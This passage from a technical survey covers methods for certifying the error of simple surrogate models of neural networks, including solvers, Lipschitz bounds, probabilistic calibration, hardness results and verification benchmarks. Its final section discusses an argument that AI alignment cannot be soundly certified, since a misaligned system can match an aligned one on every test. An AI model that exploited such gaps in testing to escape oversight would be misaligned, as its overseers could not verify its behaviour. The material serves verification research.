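At the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the example network returns 0, 0 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error at these points is 0.5x + 0.25, which misses each of them by 0.25. Its maximum error over the whole interval is twice as large, because at x = 0.5 the network returns 1 and the line gives 0.5. We can't detect this from the three outputs, since a network that rose steadily from 0 to 1 would return the same values. The error at sampled inputs therefore doesn't bound the error between them unless we also know something about how the function behaves there.

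| Inputs in the sample | Fitted line | Largest error on the sample | Largest error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, at x = 0.5 |
| −1, 0, 0.5, 1 | (2x + 1)/3 | 0.33 | 0.33, at x = −1, 0 and 0.5 |

Adding the counterexample 0.5 and refitting gives (2x + 1)/3, whose error on the sample equals its error on the whole interval. No line does better, because a better one would have to lie above this line at −1 and 0.5 but below it at 0, and two straight lines can't cross twice. The loop ends here if the tolerance is 1/3, but it would have to split the cell if the tolerance were 0.3. Ordinary least-squares regression on the whole interval, which is more convenient, would have given 0.6875x + 0.375, with a uniform error of 0.375, only slightly more than 1/3.

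The fitted line and its error make a band 2/3 wide. On the same uncut cell, the propagated bounds had a largest gap of 2, or 1.5 with the best choice of slope. No pair of bounding lines can have a largest gap smaller than 2/3. The upper line must be at least 0 at x = −1 and at least 1 at x = 0.5, so it is at least 2/3 at x = 0, where the lower line can be at most 0.

A fitted envelope can also be simple even when its proof is enormous, unlike an envelope saved from the billion parts of the quadrotor proof. To prove the error of 1/3, the solver has to handle the inputs below 0, between 0 and 0.5, and above 0.5 separately, but the envelope is still a single band.

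### Finding the worst input

For a ReLU network, *mixed-integer programming* can find the largest error exactly. This is linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU, with input s and output z, gets a switch t that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ s, z ≤ s + Mt, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M(1 − t),

where M is a large constant. If t = 0, the first two constraints force z to equal s. If t = 1, the last two force z to be 0. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, use this encoding to find the range of a network's output. To bound a surrogate's error instead, we maximise f(x) − g(x) and then g(x) − f(x). For a tree, we do this once per leaf and add the tests on the path to that leaf as further constraints.

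The example network has two switches, so there are four settings, one of which no input produces. In each of the other three, the error is linear, so its extremes are at the ends of that setting's interval. A real network has far too many settings to list, so the solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a maximum at least as large as the true one. It then applies branch and bound to the switches, dropping any branch whose maximum is no larger than the worst error found so far. If we stop it early, the larger of the worst error found and the largest maximum among the unfinished branches is still a valid bound.

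Dutta and colleagues speed this up by alternating the solver with a fast local search, which climbs to an input where small changes no longer increase the output. The solver then only has to decide whether any input produces an output more than a margin δ above that one. If none does, the output found by the local search plus δ is a proven upper bound within δ of the true maximum. They report that the method scaled consistently from networks of 100 units to more than 6,000, although the worst-case running time is exponential.

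The method assumes that the inputs form a bounded polytope and that every unit is piecewise linear. A smooth unit such as tanh needs a piecewise linear approximation with its own error term. The constant M must also be large enough. In the example, the second unit's input falls as low as −3, so M must be at least 3. With M = 1, the constraints would exclude every x below 0, and the supposed proof would cover only half of the domain.

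*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers instead take a formula about real numbers and either find values that make it true or prove that there are none. Here the formula is that x is in the cell and |f(x) − g(x)| > ε. The engineer has to propose ε, usually a little more than the largest error on the sample. For the line 0.5x + 0.25 and ε = 0.25, any x strictly between 1/3 and 1 is a counterexample, and the solver may return any of them. SMT solvers can handle formulas with sines, exponentials and roots, but they need an exact formula for both functions and slow down badly as the formulas grow.

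*Lipschitz-based search* needs only function values and a number L that limits how fast the error can change. If the samples are a distance h apart, every input is within h/2 of a sample, so the error can exceed the largest sampled error by at most Lh/2. For the line 0.5x + 0.25, the error changes by at most 1.5 per unit of x. The three original samples give a proven bound of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is twice the true value. Spacing the samples 0.1 apart lowers the bound to 0.575.

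L has to be proven to hold over the whole cell, since estimating it from samples would bring back the original problem. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights quickly gives an upper bound on the network's slope, but for the example network this bound is 4, while the steepest slope is only 2. Adding the slope of the line makes L = 4.5, and the three samples then prove only that the error is at most 2.5.

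Singh, Shen and Yong (2018), in *Mesh-Based Affine Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems with Tighter Bounds*, use a correction of this kind to bound a known formula, not a network, between two linear functions in each box. Linear programming finds the closest pair of linear functions that encloses the formula at the points of a grid. The method then moves both functions outwards to allow for the space between the points, and splits the box if the gap between the functions is too wide. For the formula x·cos y, keeping the gap to at most 0.05 took 3,376 boxes using a Lipschitz constant and 256 using a bound on the second derivative. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its bends, so only the Lipschitz version, which needs more boxes, carries over directly.

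A cell can also have several lines on each side. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound the value of a pixel as an image rotates, shrinks or shifts. They fit lines to samples, use Lipschitz-based branch and bound to compute an upper bound on the largest violation, and shift the lines by that bound. The upper function is the minimum of several lines, and the lower function is the maximum. For the example network, the minimum of (2x + 2)/3 and 1 is a valid upper function on the whole domain. The first line, the upper edge of the fitted band, rises to 1.33, but the second caps the function at 1, which proves the limit of 1.2 without cutting the domain.

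Batten and colleagues passed their pixel bounds to a network verifier and tested 50 images of handwritten digits. With two lines per side instead of one, they could verify a small convolutional network on 48% of the images for rotations, up from 20%, and on 50% for shearing, up from 18%.

### Neural abstractions

Control theory has the most developed version of the whole loop of fitting a simple model and then certifying its error, though there the neural network is usually the simple model. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses a small ReLU network to approximate a known differential equation, which gives the rate of change of a system's state. Once the network's error is certified, the network and its error bound form a piecewise linear envelope around the equation.

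Gradient descent fits the network to sampled states, and an SMT solver called dReal searches for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If dReal finds one, the method adds it and some nearby points to the sample and resumes training. Once dReal proves the bound, every path the real system can follow is also a path of the network model with a disturbance no larger than the bound. If no path of this model with the disturbance reaches a dangerous state, no path of the real system does. The converse fails, because the disturbance also allows paths the real system can't take.

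Training determines the shapes of the network's cells. Abate and colleagues compared the network with a regular mesh, which divides the space into equal simplices (triangles, for two variables) and interpolates between their corners.

| System | Mesh cells | Mesh error bound | Network cells (average) | Network error bound (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine, 2 variables | 8 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.11 |
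| Jet engine, 2 variables | 128 | 0.083 | 61 | 0.058 |
| Steam governor, 3 variables | 24 | 3.58 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Steam governor, 3 variables | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 |
| Exponential, 2 variables | 8 | 13.7 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Exponential, 2 variables | 128 | 0.86 | 75 | 0.15 |

With about nine cells, the network's error bound for the jet engine is a twelfth of the mesh's. The comparison somewhat favors the network. The mesh figures come from a general formula based on second derivatives, so the mesh's true errors may be smaller, and nobody ran a solver to check. The network averages exclude failed runs, and on the exponential system half of the runs with the smallest network failed to certify an error of 0.5 within five minutes. The network's advantage also shrinks as the number of cells grows. For the jet engine, the mesh bound falls to a quarter each time the number of cells quadruples, while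 the network's bound only halves between 9 and 61 cells.

In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) tried other kinds of simple model, including one that is constant on each cell, like an ordinary decision tree. On a two-variable system whose equation contains a cube root, the constant model averaged 73 cells and an error of 1.97, compared with 24 cells and 0.12 for the linear model. Training may explain part of this difference. Gradient descent doesn't work on step functions, so Edwards and colleagues trained the constant models with a less efficient search, which they kept short.

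They also refined the error cell by cell. After certifying one ε for the whole domain, they used the solver to try to prove a smaller error in each cell, and kept ε wherever that failed. In the example, the two-piece surrogate (0, then x + 0.25) has a uniform error of 0.25, but refinement would reduce the error on the left-hand cell to 0. On the cube-root system, refinement halved the linear models' average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and added only two seconds to a certification time of about 15 seconds. The tool that computes the reachable states then succeeded in six of ten runs, up from three.

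One of their experiments approximated a trained network with a simpler model, as an envelope for a network requires. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of tanh units. A piecewise linear model with between four and seven cells matched it to within a certified error of 0.20, and the whole process took about 18 seconds. Piecewise constant models needed 63 cells on average and still had an error of 1.83. The loop can therefore produce a small model of a real network with a proven error bound, at least when there are only two inputs.

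### Larger networks

The SMT solver limits this approach. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a search over boxes of inputs. Most of its tests again approximate a known formula with a network. In each box, the method computes a linear approximation to the formula and a proven limit on the approximation's error. An ordinary network verifier can then compare the network with that linear function. If the verifier reports a possible violation, the method evaluates the original formula at that input to check whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the linear approximation was too coarse, and the method splits the box.

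This cut the certification time from 459 seconds to 0.56 seconds for a one-variable model of a water tank and a network with three layers of 64 units. The method also certified a network approximation of a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, while the SMT-based method had not finished after an hour.

A search over boxes is also useful when the bound fails somewhere. In one test, a network predicted the next 50 states of a two-variable system whose exact solution is known. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the search found 29 predicted values that were wrong by more than the tolerance of 0.1. All 29 came from two starting states near a corner of the domain. The search certified 99.03% of the domain, so an engineer could use the network there and a fallback elsewhere.

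In a further experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues bounded one network with another. The larger network, with five layers of 1,024 units, had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They trained a network with five layers of 128 units to imitate it, and used CROWN to compute linear bounds on the larger one in each box. The search proved that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 on a domain 60 units wide in each direction. It took 89 hours on a desktop processor and examined 3.5 million boxes. The larger network had 4.2 million parameters, so the loop can work on more than toy networks, but this one had only three inputs. The surrogate has 67,000 parameters, which makes it far more complex than a line or a small tree.

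*Piecewise affine abstraction* simplifies the units inside a network. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* applies it to networks in which each unit has its own learned curve instead of a ReLU. The method replaces each curve with a few straight pieces and records the largest error, e. If a unit's input is already off by d, its output is off by at most e + Λd, where Λ is the curve's steepest slope. Following these errors through the layers bounds the whole network's error by a weighted sum of the units' errors. The method uses the weights to distribute a fixed number of pieces where they reduce the bound most. A mixed-integer program then computes the range of the output, with all the errors included.

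With an average of five pieces per curve and the smallest input range tested, this gave narrower output ranges than an equal distribution of pieces on 10 of 13 networks, and wider ones on two. For a weather model with 22,000 parameters, the width of the output range fell from 0.715 to 0.511. For a network with 53,000 parameters, the computation ran out of time in nearly every setting. The researchers measured each curve's error at 1,000 grid points and omitted the correction for the space between them, which had seemed negligible in the cases they checked by hand. The reported ranges are therefore not strictly proven, because the error could be larger between the points, as in the example with three samples. The simplified network is easier for a solver to handle, but it isn't a simple model as a whole, because the pieces in different units combine into a very large number of cells.

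### Guarantees that hold with a probability

Many networks are too large for any of these proofs, and sometimes an engineer can run a network but can't see its weights. Statistical methods still work in these cases, but their guarantees cover most inputs from a certain distribution instead of every input.

*Quantile regression* fits a function meant to lie above a chosen share of the outputs. To aim for 99%, it penalises the function 99 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high. Two such fits, one near the bottom of the outputs and one near the top, make a band. Fitting a constant to the example network at the 70% level, with inputs spread evenly over the domain, gives 0.8, which the network exceeds whenever x is above 0.4. The 70% describes the inputs used for fitting, and without a further step the method guarantees nothing about new ones.

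*Conformal calibration* gives a probabilistic bound on a simple model's error after the model has been fitted. After fitting a surrogate g to the network f, the engineer draws m new inputs independently from a chosen distribution and sorts the errors |f(x) − g(x)| from smallest to largest. For an acceptable failure rate p, the error in position (m + 1)(1 − p), rounded up, becomes the half-width of a band around g. For one more input from the same distribution, the network's output lies inside the band with probability at least 1 − p.

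That probability averages over the calibration sample as well as the new input, so an unlucky sample can give a band that covers too little. With m = 1,000 and p = 1%, ℓ is 991, and only about 54% of calibration samples give a band that covers more than 99% of the distribution. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore state the guarantee at two levels. With a confidence c over the choice of calibration sample, the band covers more than 1 − p of the distribution, where

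c = 1 − F(1 − p),

and F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. Using the third-largest error (ℓ = 998) raises the confidence to 99.7%.

Even then, the network can violate its specification although the guarantee is true. For example, the original f can serve as the surrogate for the altered network with a narrow tent between 0.8 and 0.802. An input drawn uniformly from the domain has a 0.1% chance of landing in the tent. In about 92% of calibration samples, fewer than three of the 1,000 inputs land there, so the third-largest error is 0 and the band has zero width. The resulting guarantee, that the surrogate is exactly right on more than 99% of inputs, is correct, but the network still violates the specification by reaching 2 at x = 0.801.

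A *probabilistically certified trust region* supports a similar statement about the neighbourhood of one input. The engineer fixes a region and a tolerance, draws N random inputs from the region, and checks that the surrogate is within the tolerance at all of them. If the surrogate missed the tolerance on a share p of the region or more, all N checks would pass with probability at most (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, 688 passes out of 688 give 99.9% confidence that the surrogate is within the tolerance on more than 99% of the region, as measured by the sampling distribution. The engineer has to fix the region before drawing the inputs, because trying many regions on one sample and keeping the largest that passes would overstate the confidence.

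These methods are attractive mainly because they scale. Hashemi and colleagues study networks that label every pixel of an image. An earlier method fitted a small ReLU network as a surrogate, used a verifier to compute all its possible outputs, and widened the result by a calibrated error. When the perturbations covered more of the image, the verifier ran out of time or memory. Their newer method builds the surrogate from a convex set around sampled outputs, which requires no extra training.

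Networks with many outputs also need a joint guarantee. If each of 100 outputs has its own 99% guarantee, the failures could all fall on different inputs and leave no input for which all 100 guarantees hold. Calibrating one score, such as the largest error over all outputs, avoids this.

Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if its label stays the same under every allowed perturbation, and they describe the perturbed images as adversarial. However, the probability in their guarantee refers to perturbations drawn at random from a chosen distribution. An attacker can instead search for the inputs that the guarantee leaves out, and for the network with the tent could choose 0.801 every time.

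Rare inputs cause problems even without an attacker. A controller that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure rate of 1% would put an average of 360 of them outside the band. Successive inputs are also similar, so a system that enters a region where outputs fall outside the band may stay there for many steps. If the operating conditions change, the inputs no longer come from the calibration distribution, and the stated probability doesn't apply.

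## How many cells are needed, and what does that rule out?

Cutting a cell into smaller pieces tightens propagated bounds and lets a simple function follow the network more closely, but it also increases the number of cells. An envelope is useful only if a computer can find and store all of its cells, and a person can read it only if it has far fewer cells than a computer could handle.

### Where to cut

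Suppose we want a surrogate that stays within 0.1 of the example network everywhere on [−1, 1]. A *uniform grid* has cells of equal width. The network's output changes by at most 2 per unit of x, so a constant can stay within 0.1 of it on a cell 0.1 wide, and the grid needs 20 cells. *Bisection* repeatedly halves the cell with the largest gap. It leaves [−1, 0] and [0.5, 1] whole, because the output is flat there, and cuts [0, 0.5] into eight, for a total of ten cells. Any partition with constant leaves needs at least five cells, because the outputs run from 0 to 1 and each constant covers a band 0.2 wide.

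| Cuts | Leaves | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | constant | 20 |
| Bisection | constant | 10 |
| Best possible | constant | 5 |
| At the two bends | linear | 3, with no error |

Bisection also finds the three exact linear pieces, but only because the bends lie at 0 and 0.5. If a bend were at 0.3, repeated halving would never land on it, and each split would only halve the error next to it.

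With two or more inputs, the direction of the cut matters too. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), for x and y between 0 and 1. The network bends along the diagonal x = y, and no test on a single feature can cut along that line. On a square of side s in the top right corner, linear propagation gives an upper bound of 1 + s/2, so bisection can prove a limit of 1.01 but never the true maximum of 1. Repeatedly quartering the squares on the diagonal takes 94 cells to bring linear leaves within 0.01 of the network, while a single cut along the diagonal gives an exact envelope with two cells.

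Hjort and Rezine's method looks for cuts of this kind. It picks an unstable ReLU and uses the linear bounds that bound propagation has already computed on that unit's input to cut the domain into up to three parts: one where the unit is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and a strip between them where it is undecided. A linear program then finds the extent of each part. This program is small because it involves only the inputs and the cuts, not the rest of the network.

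On the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, slanted cuts led to fewer cells than ReluVal, an older verifier that halves one feature at a time, in 93.53% of cases. In one case, 64 cells were enough where ReluVal needed 33,000. But the slanted-cut method was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because solving its linear programs takes time. Its cells are also harder to read, since each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

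### The network's own regions

Taken to its limit, this approach cuts the domain wherever any ReLU switches on or off, so the network is linear in every cell and the envelope has no gap. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network equals a model tree of this kind. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes how to build one. Each level of the tree tests whether one unit is active, so a network with n units becomes a tree of depth n.

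Such a tree has up to 2ⁿ leaves. Many of them may be empty, like the one in the example network that would need x to be below 0 and above 0.5. Still, the number can be very large. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) quotes a formula from 2014 for how many regions a network can have at least, if its weights are chosen to produce many. For p inputs and hidden layers of widths p₁ to p_L, it is

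⌊p₁/p⌋ᵖ × … × ⌊p_{L−1}/p⌋ᵖ × [C(p_L, 1) + … + C(p_L, p)],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The ACAS Xu networks are small, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The formula gives 10⁵ for each of the first five layers and about 2.4 million for the last, or 2.4 × 10³¹ regions in total. The upper limit of 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰.

A trained network may have far fewer regions than its size allows. But Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so a network can be far smaller than the tree it represents.

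### The cost of a grid

An envelope with some slack can have fewer cells than the exact tree, and we can work out how many a grid needs. Let the domain be [0, 1]^d, so each of the d features runs from 0 to 1. Assume f has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, so if no feature changes by more than r, the output changes by at most Lr.

Divide the domain into cubes of side s, and give each cube a constant leaf equal to the output at its centre. No feature is more than s/2 from its value at the centre, so the error is at most Ls/2. To keep this below a tolerance ε, we need s ≤ 2ε/L. That takes L/2ε cells along each axis, rounded up to a whole number, and about

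(L/2ε)^d

cells in all. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are 50 cells along each axis.

We might hope that a cleverer partition would avoid the exponent. For some functions it would, but others defeat every partition into convex cells, a class that includes all boxes and polytopes. Let w be a zigzag on [0, 1] with 24 equal teeth and slopes of 10 and −10, so that it rises from 0 to 0.208 and falls back 24 times. Define

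f(x) = min(w(x₁), w(x₂), …, w(x_d)).

This function f has Lipschitz constant 10, a peak of height 0.208 at the centre of each of 24^d cubes, and value 0 on the walls between them. If a cell contains two peaks, it also contains the line between them, which crosses a wall. A linear leaf within 0.1 of f at both peaks is at least 0.108 all along that line. At the wall f is 0, so the leaf is off by more than 0.1. Every cell can therefore contain at most one peak, wherever we put the cuts and whether the leaves are constant or linear.

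| Inputs | Cells that are always enough (50^d) | Cells that the zigzag function needs (at least 24^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 576 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹³ |

A network with about 500 units can compute this function for ten inputs. Each zigzag takes 48 ReLUs, and we can take minimums with the identity min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Yet any envelope of the ten-input function with a gap of at most 0.2 needs at least 60 trillion cells.

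Ordinary functions can need far fewer cells. If f is smooth, the error of a linear leaf shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so the number of cells grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d/2) instead of (1/ε)^d. A ReLU network is exactly linear except at its bends, where it isn't smooth, so an adaptive method needs small cells only there. The bends are surfaces with one dimension fewer than the domain, so this lowers the exponent by about one, a modest reduction with ten inputs. The reduction is much larger when the output depends on only a few features. If only two of the ten matter, the tree can ignore the other eight, and 2,500 cells are enough.

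The huge numbers in the table apply only to an envelope that stays close to the network's output everywhere. One constant upper function is enough to prove that the zigzag function never exceeds 0.21.

### What the hardness results mean

Proving a specification can be difficult too. The basic problem is to decide whether any input in a given polytope makes a ReLU network's outputs violate a given linear condition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace the proof that this problem is *NP-complete* to a 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it. But if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists expect, no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem in time polynomial in the size of the network.

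The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks for true or false values that satisfy them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. If every input is exactly 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x excludes the values in between, because this term is 0 only at 0 and 1. The sum of all these terms is a small network that can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that is fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

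The result also limits how short a proof can be. A partition with a quickly checkable bound on each cell proves that no violation exists. If every true property had such a proof of reasonable size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists also doubt. So some true properties probably have no small envelope that proves them, no matter how good the search algorithm is.

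Finding all the safe inputs is harder still. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that exactly enumerating the inputs with a given output property is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. The previous problem was only to decide whether a solution exists.

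All these results concern the worst case over a class of networks, so they don't give the running time for any particular network or rule out an easy proof for it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved every instance of a benchmark made of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, with up to 100 variables each. Three verifiers also settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding violations of the other 47. The size of the ACAS Xu networks allows at least 10³¹ linear regions.

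Other cases remain hard in practice. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained in ways meant to make proofs easier. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the properties overall and 14% of those for one network. Difficulty also depends on how the weights represent a function. Another benchmark uses a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs but exactly the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Both versions have the same smallest possible envelope, but a verifier may have much more trouble finding it for the rewritten one.

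### Boxes that are almost certainly right

Marzari and colleagues respond to the #P-hardness result by giving up certainty. Their method, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes of inputs on which a network's output has a chosen property, such as a controller preferring one action to the others. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and run the network on each.
2. Train many shallow decision trees, each on a different random selection of these inputs, to predict whether the property holds.
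3. Take every box-shaped leaf that contains only inputs with the property.
4. Check that the box contains at least n inputs, or draw n new ones from inside it. Keep the box only if the property holds for all of them.

The calculation is the same as for a certified trust region. To show that the property holds on at least a share R of the box, with an acceptable failure rate δ, the method needs n = ln δ / ln R inputs. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, so each box needs 1,379 inputs.

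The table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, an earlier probabilistic method that uses a single tree, and with PREMAP, which uses bound propagation and is sound. It gives the number of boxes, the estimated share of property-satisfying inputs those boxes cover, and the running time. The coverage target was 90% for the first and last tasks and 75% for the other two.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
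|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 15 boxes, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122 boxes, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15 boxes, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 66 boxes, 75.5%, 32 s | 72 boxes, 76.5%, 2 s | 22 boxes, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 boxes, 75.1%, 85 s | 440 boxes, 76.5%, 12 s | 42 boxes, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 1,002 boxes, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929 boxes, 85.0%, 260 s | 136 boxes, 90.1%, 66 s |

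On the first task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds and produced 131 polytopes. PREMAP's boxes contained no wrong inputs, while wrong inputs made up about 0.3% of RF-ProVe's boxes on the last three tasks. Without the check in step 4, that share rose to about 3.5% on the last two. A leaf may look pure only because it contains too few samples.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so in the worst case we should expect about one impure box to be accepted among 1,024 candidates. Dividing δ by the number of candidates would solve this and only double the sample, to 2,761 inputs per box. The coverage guarantee is a bigger problem because the training sample it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For trees of depth five with four features, the theorem requires more than a billion inputs, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are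 therefore estimates from random samples.

RF-ProVe's boxes can't replace the cells of a sound envelope, since even a 99.5% pure box may contain a dangerous input. They could still be good candidates for cells. An engineer could send the 136 boxes of the last task to a verifier, keep those it proves, and split the rest into smaller boxes.

### Image models

Verifiers can handle much larger networks than those controllers. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows the best results on that classifier's benchmark and five others.

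| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | small changes to one photograph, from a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generator and the network that checks its images | up to 68 million | 5 | small ranges | 8 proved, 12 violated, 1 undecided |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | the whole square [−2, 2]² | 20 proved, 12 violated |
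| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one photograph | 127 proved, 33 violated, 40 undecided |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one photograph | 123 of 200 proved |
| Safety certificates for controllers | up to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | every state within fixed bounds | 6 proved, 6 violated |

The table gives α,β-CROWN's result for the vision transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties, but it made ten incorrect claims on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed nearly all the properties with known violations, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

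The number of inputs appears to be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. The networks verified on a whole domain have at most six inputs, and those with thousands of inputs have guarantees only for small regions around individual images. In the vision transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255 in either direction. This region covers 2/255 of the range of each of 3,072 inputs, so it would take about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ boxes of that size to cover all possible images. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody has a formula for the set of realistic ones.

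One way round this is to put an image generator in front of the network. A benchmark called LinearizeNN does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator turns four numbers into an image: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that vary the surroundings. The generator and controller form a single network with four inputs and 203,000 parameters.

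This benchmark also directly tests an envelope. Its designers approximated the controller with a linear function on each cell, and the verifiers had to check whether the output stays within a stated margin of that function. Several verifiers settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding one violation. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so the engineer still has to show that real camera images resemble them closely enough.

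Memory limits verification too. Linear propagation stores coefficient matrices alongside the network's weights, and standard verifiers require both to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors, which lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Splitting the coefficient matrices as well nearly halved the memory but required interval bounds for some layers, which moved the output bounds by more than 700 on a six-layer network. Extra hardware allows somewhat larger networks, but it can't offset a number of cells that multiplies with every added input.

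Even a complete set of cells might not explain an image model, because a leaf that tests whether pixel 1,204 is brighter than 0.4 means little to a person. Marzari and colleagues left image data out of their experiments partly for this reason. For a controller, a box is a range of speeds and positions, which an engineer can interpret.

### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every sequence in the domain. Universal proofs therefore need a domain with structure that the verifier can exploit, such as all the sequences that match a grammar. The same paper argues that limiting the model's Lipschitz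 constant is no substitute for such structure, because training a model to satisfy the limit lowers its accuracy and the resulting certificates are weak.

Verifiers usually work with boxes of numbers, and a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. We could draw a box around an embedding and bound the model's output on it. But a small box contains only one token, and almost every other point in it corresponds to no text. If the box is large enough to include a second token, the two may have unrelated meanings. Unlike a cell such as "speed between 20 and 30", a box of token embeddings has no obvious meaning.

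The safeNLP benchmark shows how researchers deal with this on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising certain medical questions. For each sentence, its designers generated variations with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each whole variation into a point defined by 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't, called a violation. The leading verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding violations in 662. A violation might be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box. A proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

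Work on language models themselves has mostly aimed at weaker or more local guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates for bounded neighbourhoods of an input, aimed at models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both small by current standards. It relies on the way transformers repeatedly normalise their internal values. After this step, a vector's d entries average 0 and their squares sum to d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude. This stops the bounds from growing without limit through the layers. However, the smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 entries, so the limit allows each entry a range about 55 wide, when a typical entry is around 1. The limit is also the same for a tiny change to the input as for a large one, so it can't show that the tiny change is harmless.

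*BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of a language model with simpler certified parts and combines their errors into a bound for the whole model. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the researchers measured each part's error on a set of test prompts. The theorem that combines the errors is formally proved, but the measured values are not, and the researchers say they offer no formal guarantee for all inputs.

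### Is a general proof impossible?

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that these difficulties are permanent, because no procedure can certify the alignment of AI systems while being sound, complete over the full input domain, and fast. The first of two separate arguments for this rests on the NP-completeness result and, for systems that can carry out any computation, on a theorem that no algorithm can decide what an arbitrary program does. Agarwal notes that only the NP-completeness result applies to deployed language models, because their context and precision are limited.

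The other argument is statistical. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and a bad system might behave exactly like a good one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when x is above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test falls between 0.04 and 0.06, the thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 give identical results. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to methods that read the weights. Anyone who can see θ can compare it with 0.05. Bound propagation covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

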